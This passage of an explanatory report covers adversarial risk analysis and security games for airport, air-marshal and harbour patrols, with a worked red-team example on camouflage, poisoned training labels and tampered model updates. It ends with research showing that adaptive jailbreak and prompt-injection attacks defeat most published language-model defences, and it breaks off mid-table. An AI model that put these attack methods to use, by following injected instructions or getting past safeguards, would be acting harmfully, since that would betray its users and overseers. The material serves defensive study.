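The National Research Council's 2008 review of the bioterrorism assessment included a model that adds the government's response after an attack. Brown, Carlyle and Wood call it a defender-attacker-defender model in *Optimizing Department of Homeland Security Defense Investments*. The government first makes investments too large to hide, such as vaccine stockpiles. The terrorist sees them and chooses the most damaging attack. The government then decides how to use what its investments have made available to limit the harm.

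Their example has three possible attacks. With a budget of 3, the government can buy one of two programmes, which cost 2 and 3, but not both. The expected damage before any response is:

| Investment | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Programme costing 2 | 10 | 5 | 7 |
| Programme costing 3 | 6 | 8 | 7 |

The cheaper programme leaves attack 1 at full strength, so the government buys the other one, which limits the damage to 8. This programme also makes two responses possible. One reduces the damage from attack 2 or attack 3 by 1 unit, and the other reduces the damage from attack 2 by 2 units but does nothing against attack 3. If the government splits its effort equally between them, the damage from attack 2 falls from 8 to 6.5 and the damage from attack 3 falls from 7 to 6.5. The damage from attack 1 stays at 6, so the expected damage is 6.5.

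The calculation also gives the terrorist's most damaging strategy, which is to choose attacks 2 and 3 with probability 0.5 each and never choose attack 1. These probabilities depend on the damage estimates and would change if the government bought something else. Brown and colleagues suggest using them to direct intelligence-gathering towards signs of the most likely and most lethal attacks.

The figure of 6.5 is a deliberately cautious estimate, because the government in this model must divide its effort without knowing which attack has occurred. If it could identify the attack first, it would choose the better response each time and limit the damage to 6. Brown and colleagues accepted such simplifications because they lacked the technology to solve a model with many alternating stages of all-or-nothing decisions.

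For very large problems, they describe a procedure that resembles a war game between a red team and a blue team. In the same example with a bigger budget, the government starts with no defence, and the attacker chooses attack 3, which causes damage of 10. The government then picks the best defence against attack 3 and expects damage of 2, but the attacker switches to attack 1 and causes damage of 5. In the next round, the government finds a defence that limits the damage from either attack to 3.5, and neither side can improve. A planner who stopped after the second step, with a defence built for the last attack he saw, would have expected damage of 2 and suffered 5.

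### At the airport, in the air and in the harbour

The best-known applications schedule guards. In August 2007, police at Los Angeles International Airport began using a program called ARMOR to decide where to set up vehicle checkpoints, and that November they extended it to dog patrols. They had previously alternated the checkpoints, which an observer could learn to predict. ARMOR calculates how often each combination of checkpoints should appear, then draws a schedule at random using those probabilities.

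Pita and colleagues, who built it, allowed for several types of attacker, from petty criminals to well-financed terrorists. The police have to estimate how probable each type is, so the model still uses a likelihood, but of who is attacking rather than what he will do. In a test with two types, the recommended schedule stayed the same as the probability of one type varied from 10% to 90%. The game was not zero-sum, because a terrorist might welcome the publicity even if the police caught him.

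To test the schedules, Pita and colleagues calculated the police's expected payoff against an attacker who responds perfectly. Three dog units on ARMOR's schedule gave a higher payoff than six units assigned to terminals with equal probability. This shows that the program works well within its model, but the result depends on the payoffs and the attacker being as the model assumes. They also report that the police were pleased and made several arrests at ARMOR's checkpoints, typically of people trying to bring weapons into the airport by car. They do not say how many arrests the old checkpoints produced, and people who carry weapons in their cars may not be the attackers who study the schedule.

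The Federal Air Marshal Service, which puts undercover officers on commercial flights, had a much larger problem, with tens of thousands of flights a day. In *IRIS*, Tsai, Rathi and colleagues explain why the service could not simply follow the record of past attacks. An intelligent attacker would notice that places with few past attacks got little protection, and would start attacking them.

Nobody could enter payoffs for so many flights by hand. Tsai and colleagues had the program calculate them from attributes such as a flight's route and number of passengers, combined using the threat-vulnerability-consequence formula. In one test, this reduced the number of entries from 10,284 to 114. This method also risks reintroducing the old likelihood score. If the "threat" attribute includes a guess about which flights terrorists will choose, the program will treat that guess as part of a flight's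 value.

In simulations, patrols weighted by each flight's value did 9% worse than IRIS's schedule across the whole region studied, and uniform patrols did 19% worse. The simulations used real flights, but many other inputs were random, and the simulated attacker always responded perfectly. The air marshals were still reviewing IRIS in December 2008 and began using it in 2009.

The most informative evaluation comes from the US Coast Guard, which has used a program called PROTECT to schedule patrols in the port of Boston since April 2011. In *PROTECT*, An, Shieh and colleagues (2012) published patrol records from before and after the program was introduced, with the exact counts blurred for security. Under the old schedules, patrols peaked on one day of the week and were scarce on another, and valuable targets got less attention on some days than on others. Both patterns disappeared after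 the change. This is direct evidence that the patrols became harder to predict, but it doesn't show whether anyone had been trying to predict them.

The Coast Guard also set up a mock attacker team, the Adversarial Perspective Team. Its members assessed the port from the viewpoint of attackers linked to al-Qaeda, given their aims, skills and resources. They assessed the patrols before and after PROTECT and concluded that deterrence had improved, but An and colleagues give no figures for this. The team was also not independent, because it had helped to shape the program.

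Boat crews had documented no illicit activity before the change but began reporting it afterward. The port's business partners said that the Coast Guard seemed to be everywhere, although the number of boats had not increased. But the crews also received better guidance on how to patrol at about the same time, so the schedules may explain only part of these results. Crews who look harder will also report more crime even if nothing else changes.

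None of the three evaluations could show that a program prevented a terrorist attack, because such attacks are so rare that a port or an airport can go decades without one, whatever schedule it uses. Kim and colleagues write that these systems have saved the US government more than $100 million, which is a good reason to use them but little evidence of how attackers responded.

### Attackers who make mistakes

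Real attackers don't calculate perfectly, and PROTECT was the first deployed system to allow for this. It uses the quantal response model, in which an attacker is more likely to choose better options but sometimes chooses worse ones. The probability that he attacks target $i$ is

$$q_i = \frac{e^{\lambda U_a(i,t)}}{\sum_k e^{\lambda U_a(k,t)}},$$

where $\lambda$ measures how closely he follows his own interests. At $\lambda = 0$ he picks at random, and as $\lambda$ grows he approaches the perfect best response.

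Suppose the drone unit has spent its whole budget on the camouflage and $\lambda = 1$. The opponent then poisons the labels 73% of the time, tampers with the update 27% of the time and uses the useless camouflage less than 1% of the time. He does 4.7 units of damage on average, compared with 3.24 under the equalised allocation, where all his options do the same damage. Spending everything on the camouflage is better only if $\lambda$ is below about 0.05, when the opponent picks almost at random.

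For the port of Boston, An and colleagues found that an attacker with a $\lambda$ of 4 would nearly always choose the best target, and one with a $\lambda$ of 0.5 would choose almost at random. Coast Guard experts thought a broad range of values was possible, so the researchers chose 1.5, which gave the best average result across that range. In simulations, patrols planned with this value did better throughout the range than patrols planned for a perfect attacker.

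They also performed better when the patrols didn't go to plan, for instance when a crew was called away. Planning for a perfect attacker makes several targets equally attractive, so any of them becomes the weak point if its coverage falls. The drone unit's equalised allocation has the same flaw. If work on camouflage achieves 36% of a full test instead of 46%, the opponent can do 3.84 units of damage using camouflage.

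The case for quantal response comes largely from experiments in which people play the attacker. An and colleagues cite one in which it predicted participants' choices better than competing models. *Machine Learning Techniques for Stackelberg Security Games* (2016) describes the information participants receive, including the coverage of each target and both sides' rewards and penalties. A real attacker has to find out most of these numbers himself. Researchers also fit the model to the participants as a group, because they have too few choices from each person to fit it to individuals. But a defender who faces a single hostile state needs to know how that state decides rather than how an average person does.

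An alternative method, MATCH, limits how much the defender can lose when the attacker departs from his best response, without modelling how or why he does so. *Beyond Best Response* (Rahman, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier research found MATCH can beat quantal methods when the defender has the wrong value of $\lambda$.

Rahman and colleagues simulated computer networks where the defender places decoys. They planned one set of defences for a perfect attacker and another for a quantal attacker, then tested both against attackers with various values of $\lambda$. The defences planned for the quantal attacker did better in all 144 comparisons, including those where the defender had assumed the wrong $\lambda$.

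Rahman and colleagues had expected the quantal plan to protect more machines, but the two plans mostly protected the same ones, and the difference came from ties. On one network, the plan for a perfect attacker left him indifferent between five machines and was based on the assumption that he would choose the one that hurt the defender least. The simulated attackers divided their attacks among all five, which added about half a point to a loss of 77. When they scored the same network's flaws with an older version of the severity scale, the tied machines were much less alike, and the plan did about 17 points worse than forecast.

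The quantal plan did slightly worse against attackers who nearly always pick their best option. All the attackers were computer models, so the experiment shows which plan is safer when the defender's assumptions are wrong, but not which assumptions fit real hackers. The drone unit would gain almost nothing from quantal planning. Its game is zero-sum, so ties do no harm, and adjusting the budget for an opponent with a $\lambda$ of 1 would lower the expected damage by only about 0.01.

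### Unknown payoffs, hidden defences and missing attacks

The game removes the need to guess likelihoods, but it relies heavily on the damage estimates. If the tampered update would actually do 5 units of damage instead of 4, the equalised allocation would let through 4.05 units, whereas an allocation based on the right figure could have limited the damage to 3.53. Testing only the camouflage would still be worse, letting through 5. But if the unit had underestimated the camouflage, and it actually did 12 units of damage, the equalised allocation would let through 6.5, and putting the whole budget on A would have been better.

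A static ranking needs damage estimates too, so the defender has less to estimate in a zero-sum game. In other games, the defender also has to know what the attacker wants. The National Academies committee, citing a captured training manual, thought it reasonable to assume that al-Qaeda wanted to maximise whatever damage the United States wanted to minimise. It added that if a terrorist wanted something else, the result would be better for the defender. Similarly, an opponent of the drone unit who cares more about publicity than damage may choose any of the three attacks, but none of them does more than 3.24 damage. The drawback is that the unit prepares for an opponent who may be more hostile, or better informed, than the real one.

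Attackers may not see the defence, but in a zero-sum game the equalised allocation limits the damage to 3.24 whether or not they know about it. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) extends the point to many games that are not zero-sum. If a patrol that can cover a group of targets can also cover any part of that group, the defender's best strategy against an attacker who is watching is also an equilibrium strategy when both sides choose at once. The defender can then use it without knowing how well informed the attacker is.

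That result still assumes that an attacker who can't observe the defence works it out correctly, which people often fail to do. The same paper describes experiments from 2009 in which participants attacked after seeing only a few examples of the defender's behaviour. The most successful defence was designed for people with an anchoring bias, who start by assuming that the defender treats all his options alike and then adjust that assumption too little.

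Brown and colleagues considered whether a government should hide its ability to respond to an attack. If the response reduces the damage from every attack by the same percentage, hiding it achieves nothing, because the terrorist will still prefer the same attack. In that case, Brown and colleagues would publicise it in the hope of deterring him. If the response works much better against some attacks than others, secrecy might lead him to choose one that the government can handle. They warn that the effect of secrecy on a real attacker is extremely hard to predict.

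The most serious limit is that the opponent in the game can only choose attacks that the analysts have listed. Tsai and colleagues avoided a mild version of this problem by letting the simulated terrorist choose individual flights, although it would have been convenient to have him choose among round trips, which is how air marshals fly. With round trips, two flights of medium value would have looked as attractive to him as a very valuable flight paired with a nearly worthless one. A real terrorist can attack the valuable flight and ignore the other.

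If the drone unit's opponent has a fourth attack that does 5 units of damage and isn't on the list, he will use it, and the unit's balancing of the other three will not help. If the unit had known about the fourth attack, it could have limited the damage from all four to 3.67. A static ranking would have missed the attack too, but the game's forecast of 3.24 looks like a guarantee when it holds only for the attacks in the model. This is one reason to have people play the opponent, as the Coast Guard did with a team that screened possible attacks as well as judging the patrols.

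### Patrols and repairs

The patrol programs depend on randomness. If a boat guards a dock on 46% of days, an attacker who knows that figure still doesn't know whether the boat will be there tomorrow. The Coast Guard makes a new random draw for each patrol, so he learns little about the next one by watching today's.

A red team that used the same odds to choose a single test would do much worse. Suppose it can't split its budget, so it picks one weakness at random to test fully, with a 46% chance of A, 35% of B and 19% of C. Engineers repair whatever it tests, and the repair lasts. If the opponent finds out which weakness they have repaired, he uses the most damaging attack that remains. If the team tested A, he uses B and does 5 units of damage. Otherwise he uses A and does 6. The average is 5.54 units, which is worse than the 5 he would do if the team always tested A. Dividing the budget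 reduces the damage to 3.24 units because it partly repairs all three weaknesses.

A team that can run only one test should therefore choose the camouflage test, which is also first in the static ranking. The game changes only the forecast of remaining damage, which rises from 1.4 units to 5.

If the opponent never learns the result of the draw, he faces the same odds as an attacker watching a harbour, and the average damage is again 3.24. But if the repair lasts, he has time to find out. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026) models an attacker who scouts the defender's complete arrangement of sensors before he moves. The defender therefore chooses one fixed arrangement, since the attacker would see the result of any random draw.

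Some of the drone unit's work does resemble a patrol, because new training labels keep arriving and checking today's batch doesn't protect tomorrow's. Kim and colleagues propose random audits of the people who supply feedback used to train AI models, since a dishonest person could learn a fixed pattern of checks and avoid it. The unit could also inspect its labels and model updates at random, using the game to set the probabilities. It would still repair the camouflage weakness once and retest it when the model changes.

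## How does adversarial risk analysis estimate what an attacker will do?

Adversarial risk analysis (ARA) estimates the probability of each attack under each defence. The defender works through the decision from the attacker's side, as in a game, but treats the attacker's aims, beliefs and abilities as uncertain. By comparison, a static likelihood score gives an attack the same probability under every defence, and a Stackelberg game usually gives the attacker's best response a probability of 1.

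The method is Bayesian, meaning it treats probabilities as degrees of belief that people revise as they learn more. Banks, Gallego and colleagues (2020) write in *Adversarial Risk Analysis (Overview)* that the analyst can also be unsure what kind of strategic calculation the opponent is making. David Rios Insua, Jesus Rios and David Banks introduced the framework in 2009, with auctions as their main application. In *One-Sided Decision Support for Competitive Bidding*, they advise one bidder in a sealed-bid auction, who needs to forecast his rivals' bids but can't ask them what they are willing to pay.

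### Why not assume that both sides know the payoffs?

Most game theory assumes common knowledge, meaning that each player knows the other's payoffs, knows that the other knows his, and so on. This lets both players calculate the same equilibrium. Rios, Rios Insua and Banks (2009), in *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, call the assumption "strict and unrealistic". They also ask what a defender should do when a game has several equilibria.

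Rios and Rios Insua develop the argument in a later paper with the same title. Terrorists and governments don't fully know each other's aims and possible moves, and both try to conceal information. Game theorists typically handle such secrets by supposing that each player belongs to one of several types and that only he knows which. The usual version of this method requires both sides to start from the same probabilities for the types. A terrorist group and the police would have to agree on how likely each kind of terrorist is, and each would have to know that the other agreed. Rios and Rios Insua drop this requirement by advising only the defender, who needs just his own beliefs about the attacker.

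The objection is weaker against some games than others. If the drone unit's opponent can see which weaknesses the unit has repaired, he doesn't need to know the unit's payoffs, although the unit still needs to know his. The equalised allocation protects the unit even if it doesn't know his payoffs, so ARA would mainly help the unit avoid overspending on an opponent who is less hostile or less flexible than the game assumes. The airport program ARMOR already assigned probabilities to several types of attacker, so ARA and the game-theoretic approach overlap.

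### From the attacker's decision to a probability

When the attacker can see the defence, the calculation has five steps:

1. The defender writes down the attacker's options, what each outcome would be worth to him, and how likely he thinks each outcome is.
2. The defender puts a probability distribution on every quantity he is unsure of.
3. A computer draws one value from each distribution. Together the values describe one possible attacker, and the computer finds the attack that he would choose under each defence.
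4. The computer repeats this thousands of times and counts how often each attack comes out best.
5. The defender uses those shares as probabilities and picks the defence with the best expected result.

Let $U(i,s)$ be the value to the attacker of outcome $s$ of attack $i$, and $p(s \mid i,d)$ his own estimate of the chance of that outcome under defence $d$. The probability that he chooses attack $i$ is

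$$P(i \mid d) = \Pr\Big[\, i = \arg\max_k \sum_s U(k,s)\,p(s \mid k,d) \Big] \approx \frac{n_i(d)}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of simulated attackers and $n_i(d)$ is the number who choose attack $i$ under defence $d$. The outer probability reflects the defender's uncertainty about $U$ and $p$. With a static score, the assessors supply $P(i \mid d_0)$ and keep it. Here they supply beliefs about the attacker, and the computer works out a new $P(i \mid d)$ for every defence. This is what the National Research Council committee meant when it asked for probabilities of terrorists' choices to be an output of the analysis.

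Suppose, with invented figures, that the drone unit's opponent wants to do as much damage as possible and can see what the unit has repaired. He can always paint his vehicles. The unit thinks there is a 30% chance that he has an accomplice at the labelling company and, independently, a 20% chance that he can tamper with model updates. The example is simple enough to solve without a simulation:

| Opponent's choice | Before any testing | After a full test of the camouflage |
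|---|---|---|
| A: camouflage pattern | 100% | 0% |
| B: poisoned training labels | 0% | 30% |
| C: tampered model update | 0% | 14% |
| No useful attack left | 0% | 56% |

The 14% is the 70% chance that he has no accomplice times the 20% chance that he can reach the updates. After the test, the expected damage is 0.30 × 5 + 0.14 × 4, or 2.06 units. No other division of the budget lowers it further, so the red team should test the camouflage, which is also the choice the static ranking gives. But the static forecast was 1.4 units of damage, and the game's was 5.

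The recommendation changes if the unit learns that the opponent does have an accomplice. Testing only the camouflage would then leave an expected damage of 5. The best plan would spend about 55% of the budget on camouflage and 45% on labels, which would lower the expected damage to 2.98. The unit would not need to ask anyone for new likelihood scores, because only the 30% would have changed.

Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Seth Guikema had earlier proposed modelling the terrorist's decision and making each attack's probability proportional to its expected value to the terrorist. Before any testing, this would give the three drone attacks probabilities of 40%, 33% and 27%. Rios and Rios Insua object that an attacker who maximises expected value would always take the best option. Their method spreads probability over several attacks only when the defender doesn't know which one the attacker considers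 best. The quantal response model also spreads probability over several attacks, but because it assumes that the attacker sometimes chooses badly.

### An opponent who may not respond

The drone unit may also be unsure whether its opponent responds to defences at all. Let $q$ be the probability that he does, in which case he chooses the most damaging attack left. Otherwise he follows the assessors' scores of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, whatever the unit has tested. The expected damage is

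$$(1-q)\,\big[4.2(1-t_A) + 1.0(1-t_B) + 0.4(1-t_C)\big] + q\,\max\big[6(1-t_A),\ 5(1-t_B),\ 4(1-t_C)\big].$$

The best plan turns out to be one of three, depending on $q$:

| Budget shares (A, B, C) | Damage if he follows the scores | Damage if he responds | Expected damage | At $q = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100%, 0%, 0% | 1.4 | 5 | $1.4 + 3.6q$ | 3.20 |
| 80%, 20%, 0% | 2.04 | 4 | $2.04 + 1.96q$ | 3.02 |
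| 46%, 35%, 19% | 3.24 | 3.24 | 3.24 | 3.24 |

Under the likelihood scores, the 80–20 plan allows 4.2 × 0.2 + 1.0 × 0.8 + 0.4 = 2.04 units of damage. An opponent who responds to the plan can do 1.2 units with camouflage, or 4 with either poisoned labels or a tampered update, so he does 4.

The first two plans are equally good when $1.4 + 3.6q = 2.04 + 1.96q$, which gives $q = 0.64/1.64$, or about 0.39. Below that value, the unit should spend everything on the camouflage. The 80–20 plan and the equalised plan are equally good when $2.04 + 1.96q = 3.24$, which gives a $q$ of about 0.61. Above that value, the equalised plan is best.

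The middle plan spends only 20% of the budget on labels because of attack C. Each 1% of the budget moved from camouflage to labels adds 0.032 units of damage if the opponent follows the scores and removes 0.05 if he responds. But once labels receive 20%, poisoning them does no more damage than tampering with an update. To reduce the damage further, the unit has to pay for tests of both, which is worthwhile only if the opponent is quite likely to respond.

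The unit therefore needs to know only which of the three ranges $q$ falls in. If it can't tell, the 80–20 plan is the safest of the three plans. At worst, it does 0.76 units worse than the best plan for the true $q$, compared with 1.76 for spending everything on camouflage and 1.84 for the equalised plan.

$q$ is itself a likelihood score, but it describes how the opponent makes decisions, which may change more slowly than his choice of attack. It still depends partly on the defence, because an opponent is more likely to respond to a repair he can see. A unit that publicises its repairs should therefore use a higher $q$ than one that keeps them secret.

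### Air marshals, pirates and convoys

In Rios and Rios Insua's first example, the US government is deciding whether to put undercover marshals on all flights. The terrorists decide whether to attempt a hijacking without knowing the government's choice. The government thinks a hijacking would succeed 10% of the time with marshals on board and 80% of the time without them. It also thinks there is an 80% chance that it faces a group able to analyse the government's decision, and a 20% chance of facing one it knows less about.

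In 10,000 simulations, the first group attempted a hijacking 84% of the time and the second 39%, which gives an overall probability of 75%. On a scale where 100 is the best outcome for the government, the expected value was 74.0 with marshals and 45.9 without them.

This decision didn't need such a precise forecast. If $p$ is the probability of an attempt, having marshals is worth $80 - 8p$ to the government and having none is worth $100 - 72p$. Marshals are the better choice whenever $p$ is above about 31%, and it is above that even for the less aggressive group. Calculating this threshold first would have shown that a rough estimate was enough. Using a fixed probability isn't a mistake here, because the terrorists can't see which defence the government chose, so the probability of an attempt is the same for both.

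*Adversarial Risk Analysis* (2013) applies the method to a ship owner worried about Somali pirates. The owner chooses how to protect the ship, the pirates respond, and the owner then responds to them. The owner assigns probabilities to the pirates' actions by modelling how the pirates think.

More recently, *Adversarial Graph Traversal* (2026) applied ARA to a longer chain of decisions, with a convoy choosing a route through a city during an insurgency and an opponent who can make routes more costly. In a designed experiment that varied four factors, using ARA gave the convoy an advantage. The opponent in this model knows all the payoffs and costs perfectly, which a real insurgent would not.

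*Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (2026) uses much the same method for computer networks. The defender doesn't know how many protections the attacker expects or where he expects them. A computer draws many possible sets of these beliefs, finds the attacker's best route through the network for each, and then chooses the placement of protections that gives the attacker the lowest average chance of success.

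All four models use assumed or simulated opponents. They show how a defender can turn beliefs about an attacker into a decision, but they don't test whether real hijackers, pirates, insurgents or hackers choose as predicted.

### How many steps of reasoning?

An attacker who can't see the defence has to guess it, so a defender who wants to predict the attack has to estimate that guess. *Adversarial Machine Learning: Perspectives from Adversarial Risk Analysis*, by Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues, sorts attacks on machine-learning systems by how much of the defence the attacker can see. The guessing problem doesn't arise in white-box attacks, where the attacker sees the defence. In grey-box attacks, the attacker sees some of what the defender has done and infers the rest. The problem is hardest in black-box attacks.

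Researchers describe the chain of guesses in levels. A level-0 player doesn't think about his opponent, a level-1 player responds to a level-0 opponent, and so on. Rahman and colleagues, for example, include a level-1 attacker who assumes the defender has spread resources evenly.

The recommended test can depend on how many steps of reasoning the analysis includes. If the drone unit's opponent is a level-1 attacker, he expects each of his three attacks to have received a third of the budget, so he uses camouflage, which would still do 4 units of damage. A unit that predicts this tests only the camouflage. An opponent who predicts that response poisons the labels instead. A unit that thinks one step further tests only the labels, which makes camouflage the best attack again. With further steps, the recommendation keeps alternating between testing the camouflage and testing the labels.

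Rios and Rios Insua stop when the defender has no more information about the next level. They then use a distribution that favours no answer and vary it to check whether the recommendation changes. If it does, the defender should try to get more intelligence before deciding. For the more sophisticated group of hijackers, they stopped at what the group thinks the government believes about its plans, and treated every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The procedure is sensible, but the drone unit would often fail the check because each extra level can reverse its plan. It would then do better to spread its budget or find out what the opponent knows.

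Thinking further ahead can help when the defender has a good idea of what the attacker believes. In another of Rios and Rios Insua's examples, a defender has secretly divided his resources equally between two sites. The chance of stopping an attack on a site equals that site's share of the resources, so it is 50% at both. The defender thinks the attacker overestimates Site 1's share. He can move some resources before the attack, but the attacker will see the move and draw conclusions from it.

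In the simulation, the defender's best choice is to move 15% of the total resources from Site 1 to Site 2. The attacker still thinks Site 2 is weaker and has a 94% probability of attacking it, although it now has 65% of the resources. The defender's chance of stopping him rises to 0.94 × 65% + 0.06 × 35%, or about 63%. Moving much more would make the attacker suspect that Site 1 had become the weaker site. But if the defender has misjudged the attacker's beliefs and the attacker chooses Site 1, the chance of stopping him is only 35%. The move is worthwhile as long as the attacker is more likely to choose Site 2 than Site 1.

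A defender who meets the same opponent repeatedly can learn how that opponent reasons. Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues describe a program that starts with probabilities for several kinds of opponent and raises the probability of whichever kind best predicts each move. A red team preparing for a rare attack doesn't have these repeated encounters to learn from.

The method also usually assumes that the attacker maximises expected value. Rios and Rios Insua defend this by citing research which finds that terrorists tend to use limited resources where they have a good chance of doing significant damage. Guikema, McLay and Rothschild (2012) dispute that people maximise expected value. Analysts can use another decision rule instead, and that rule may not have to be exactly right. Rahman and colleagues simulated attackers who make mistakes, and found that defences planned for one pattern of mistakes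 still beat defences planned for a perfect attacker when the actual mistakes followed a different pattern.

### Spam filters and malware detectors

Machine learning allows more testing, because researchers can simulate thousands of attacks on a classifier. Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial classification*, used ARA to build a spam filter. An ordinary filter estimates how likely a message is to be spam, given its words. Theirs also accounts for the messages a spammer might have started from and how likely he was to change each of them into the one that arrived.

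One test of an adversarial risk analysis (ARA) spam filter used 4,601 emails, 1,813 of them spam, described by the presence or absence of 54 words. The simulated spammer could add one word that is common in legitimate mail. This reduced an ordinary filter's accuracy from 88.6% to 76.1% and raised the share of spam it missed from 19% to 50%. Under the same attacks, the ARA filter classified 91.9% of the emails correctly and missed 17.7% of the spam.

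The ARA filter was more accurate on attacked mail than the ordinary filter was on clean mail. Naveiro and colleagues explain that it raised fewer false alarms because its model assumed spammers would alter nearly all their messages, so it treated an unaltered message as probably legitimate. A spammer who added no words would presumably get past this filter more easily, so part of the gain depends on spammers behaving as the model predicts.

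When the spammer could add two words, a faster version of the filter still did much better than the ordinary one on three collections of email:

| Collection | Ordinary filter | ARA filter |
|---|---|---|
| UCI Spambase | 72.4% | 90.4% |
| Enron-Spam | 53.4% | 82.4% |
| Ling-Spam | 80.0% | 95.8% |

The ordinary filter missed every spam message in the last two collections.

In these tests, the filter's distributions for the spammer's aims were centred on his true aims. Naveiro and colleagues therefore ran another test in which the spammer's beliefs about the filter differed from those assumed in the filter's model. They compared the ARA filter with a game-theoretic filter that treated his beliefs as known. When his beliefs were close to those assumed, the two performed about equally well, though the ARA filter did worse if it allowed for too much uncertainty. When his beliefs were further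 away, the ARA filter was more accurate, and its accuracy stayed above 87% throughout the test. This is good evidence for modelling uncertainty about an attacker's beliefs, but the spammer was still simulated and had only the few options that the filter was built to handle.

In *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks A Bayesian Approach*, Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues (2020) extended the method to malware, using a classifier that sorts programs into trojans, adware, viruses and harmless files. The classifier was right 69% of the time on unaltered programs, but its accuracy fell to 42% when attackers could disguise up to four of a program's 76 features.

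Against an attacker who could change one feature, the undefended classifier scored 52% and the ARA version 66%. Gallego and colleagues also tried a simpler defence, which treated every program one change away from the observed one as an equally likely original. It scored 52%, the same as no defence, so the gain came from modelling what the attacker wanted rather than from merely allowing for an alteration. But the defender's distributions were again centred on the attacker's true values, so the 14-point gain is what a well-informed defender could expect.

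Computing time limits the method. A spammer who could add or remove any of 54 words would have $2^{54}$ possible alterations, about 18 quadrillion, so Naveiro and colleagues allowed only one or two additions. For images, Gallego and colleagues simulate the attacks while training the model, which then doesn't have to reconstruct the original of every picture it receives.

Adversarial training is a common defence in which engineers train a model on the worst alterations they can find. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) shows that it is a special case of this approach, in which the defender is certain which attack will come. In the paper's experiments, training against a range of possible attacks could also protect a model from kinds of attack that were not used in training.

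### Has the guesswork only moved?

ARA requires many more judgements than a likelihood score does. Even the air-marshal example, with two defences, two options for the terrorists and two kinds of terrorist, needs more than a dozen probability distributions. Rios and Rios Insua accept that real problems may have hundreds of possible decisions and that the calculations could become intractable without simplification.

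The judgements are also hard to make. The decision analyst Ralph Keeney pointed out that we could know adversaries' beliefs and preferences precisely only if they revealed their judgements, which they are unlikely to do. Supporters of ARA answer that they use distributions instead of single values for this reason, and that a forecast is easier to make when it is split into parts. An expert on the opponent's politics can estimate what the opponent wants, and an engineer can estimate whether an attack would work.

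In *Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition*, Gomez, Rios and colleagues (2024) tested how people handle the parts of a decomposed forecast. In April 2019, they asked 96 participants to forecast three decisions in the next 30 days, such as whether Theresa May, then the British prime minister, would call an election. Participants first gave a direct probability that she would call one. They then estimated the lowest chance of success at which she would go ahead, $p_B$, and her actual chance of success, $p_C$.

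Someone who thinks May's chance of success is higher than the minimum she requires should also think she will probably go ahead. In about 30% of the 288 answers, the direct forecast contradicted what those two estimates implied, and nearly 64% of participants contradicted themselves at least once. When Gomez and colleagues asked for the direct forecast again at the end, consistency improved only slightly.

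These contradictions are a reason to distrust likelihood scores that experts give without examining the attacker's decision. They don't show that estimating the parts is more accurate, because a person's first answer may have been right even if he later contradicts it. The participants also forecast the choices of public figures who weren't trying to surprise them.

Gomez and colleagues' formula for combining the parts shows where guesswork remains. If the forecaster's uncertainty about the difference between $p_C$ and $p_B$ follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the probability that the opponent acts is

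$$P(\text{act}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{p_C - p_B}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose the forecaster thinks that an attack has a 60% chance of success and that the attacker requires 50%. With a $\sigma$ of 0.1, the probability of an attack is 84%. With a $\sigma$ of 0.2 it is 69%, and as $\sigma$ grows it approaches 50%. The forecast depends heavily on how confident the forecaster is, and a figure near 50% may mean only that he knows very little about the attacker.

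So ARA moves much of the guesswork from attacks to motives, beliefs and abilities. This is still an improvement when the defence is about to change, because a repair to the classifier makes the old score for camouflage obsolete but gives the unit no reason to change its estimate of whether the opponent has an accomplice at the labelling company. Intelligence officers can also look for an accomplice, but they have no comparable way to check a score of 0.2. The advantage is much smaller when the defender knows almost nothing about the attacker, or when the attacker can't see the defence and keeps doing what he did before. In those cases, a dozen invented distributions may be no better than one invented score, and they take much longer to produce.

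## Do attacks on machine-learning systems show the same pattern?

Research on machine learning gives good reason to doubt the drone example's assumption that a full test of the camouflage attack makes camouflage useless. Researchers can attack the same defended model thousands of times and change the attack after every failure, which nobody can do with an airport or an embassy. They have often found that a defence that stops every known version of an attack fails against a new one.

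Researchers first learned this from image classifiers. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner broke defences meant to stop altered pictures from fooling a classifier. In 2020 Florian Tramèr, Carlini and two colleagues broke newer ones. Many of these defences had appeared at leading conferences, and variants of simple, known attacks often defeated them. Carlini and Tramèr later helped to repeat this work on language models, the programs behind chatbots.

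### Twelve defences and four ways to attack them

Language models face two main kinds of attack through their input. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get the model to produce something its makers prohibit, such as instructions for a weapon. In a prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in an email or web page that the model will read, hoping it will follow them instead of the user's. Prompt injection is especially dangerous when the model is an AI agent, meaning it can use tools to send messages, change files or spend money.

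In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Three add wording to the model's instructions, and three train the model on examples of attacks. Four use a separate detector to screen the model's inputs or outputs, and two rely on a check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about.

All the attacks followed the same loop. The attacker proposes some text, sees how the defended system responds, keeps the most promising attempts and revises them. Nasr and colleagues ran this loop in four ways:

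- **Gradient methods** use the model's internal numbers to calculate which changes of wording would help.
- **Reinforcement learning** trains an attacking model by rewarding it for attempts that come closer to success.
- **Search** has a language model rewrite the best attempts so far, with up to 800 queries to the target in each scenario.
- **Human red-teaming** took the form of an online competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

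On each defence, they tried whichever of the four attacks they thought most likely to work. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the defences, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. For example, a standard set of attacks had a reported success rate of 2% against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, while the search attack succeeded 96% of the time.

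Nasr and colleagues also compared fixed and adaptive attacks on the same 80 scenarios, in which an agent does office work such as managing a calendar. The fixed attack was a standard template that came with the benchmark. These are the success rates for two of the four models they used:

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, search |
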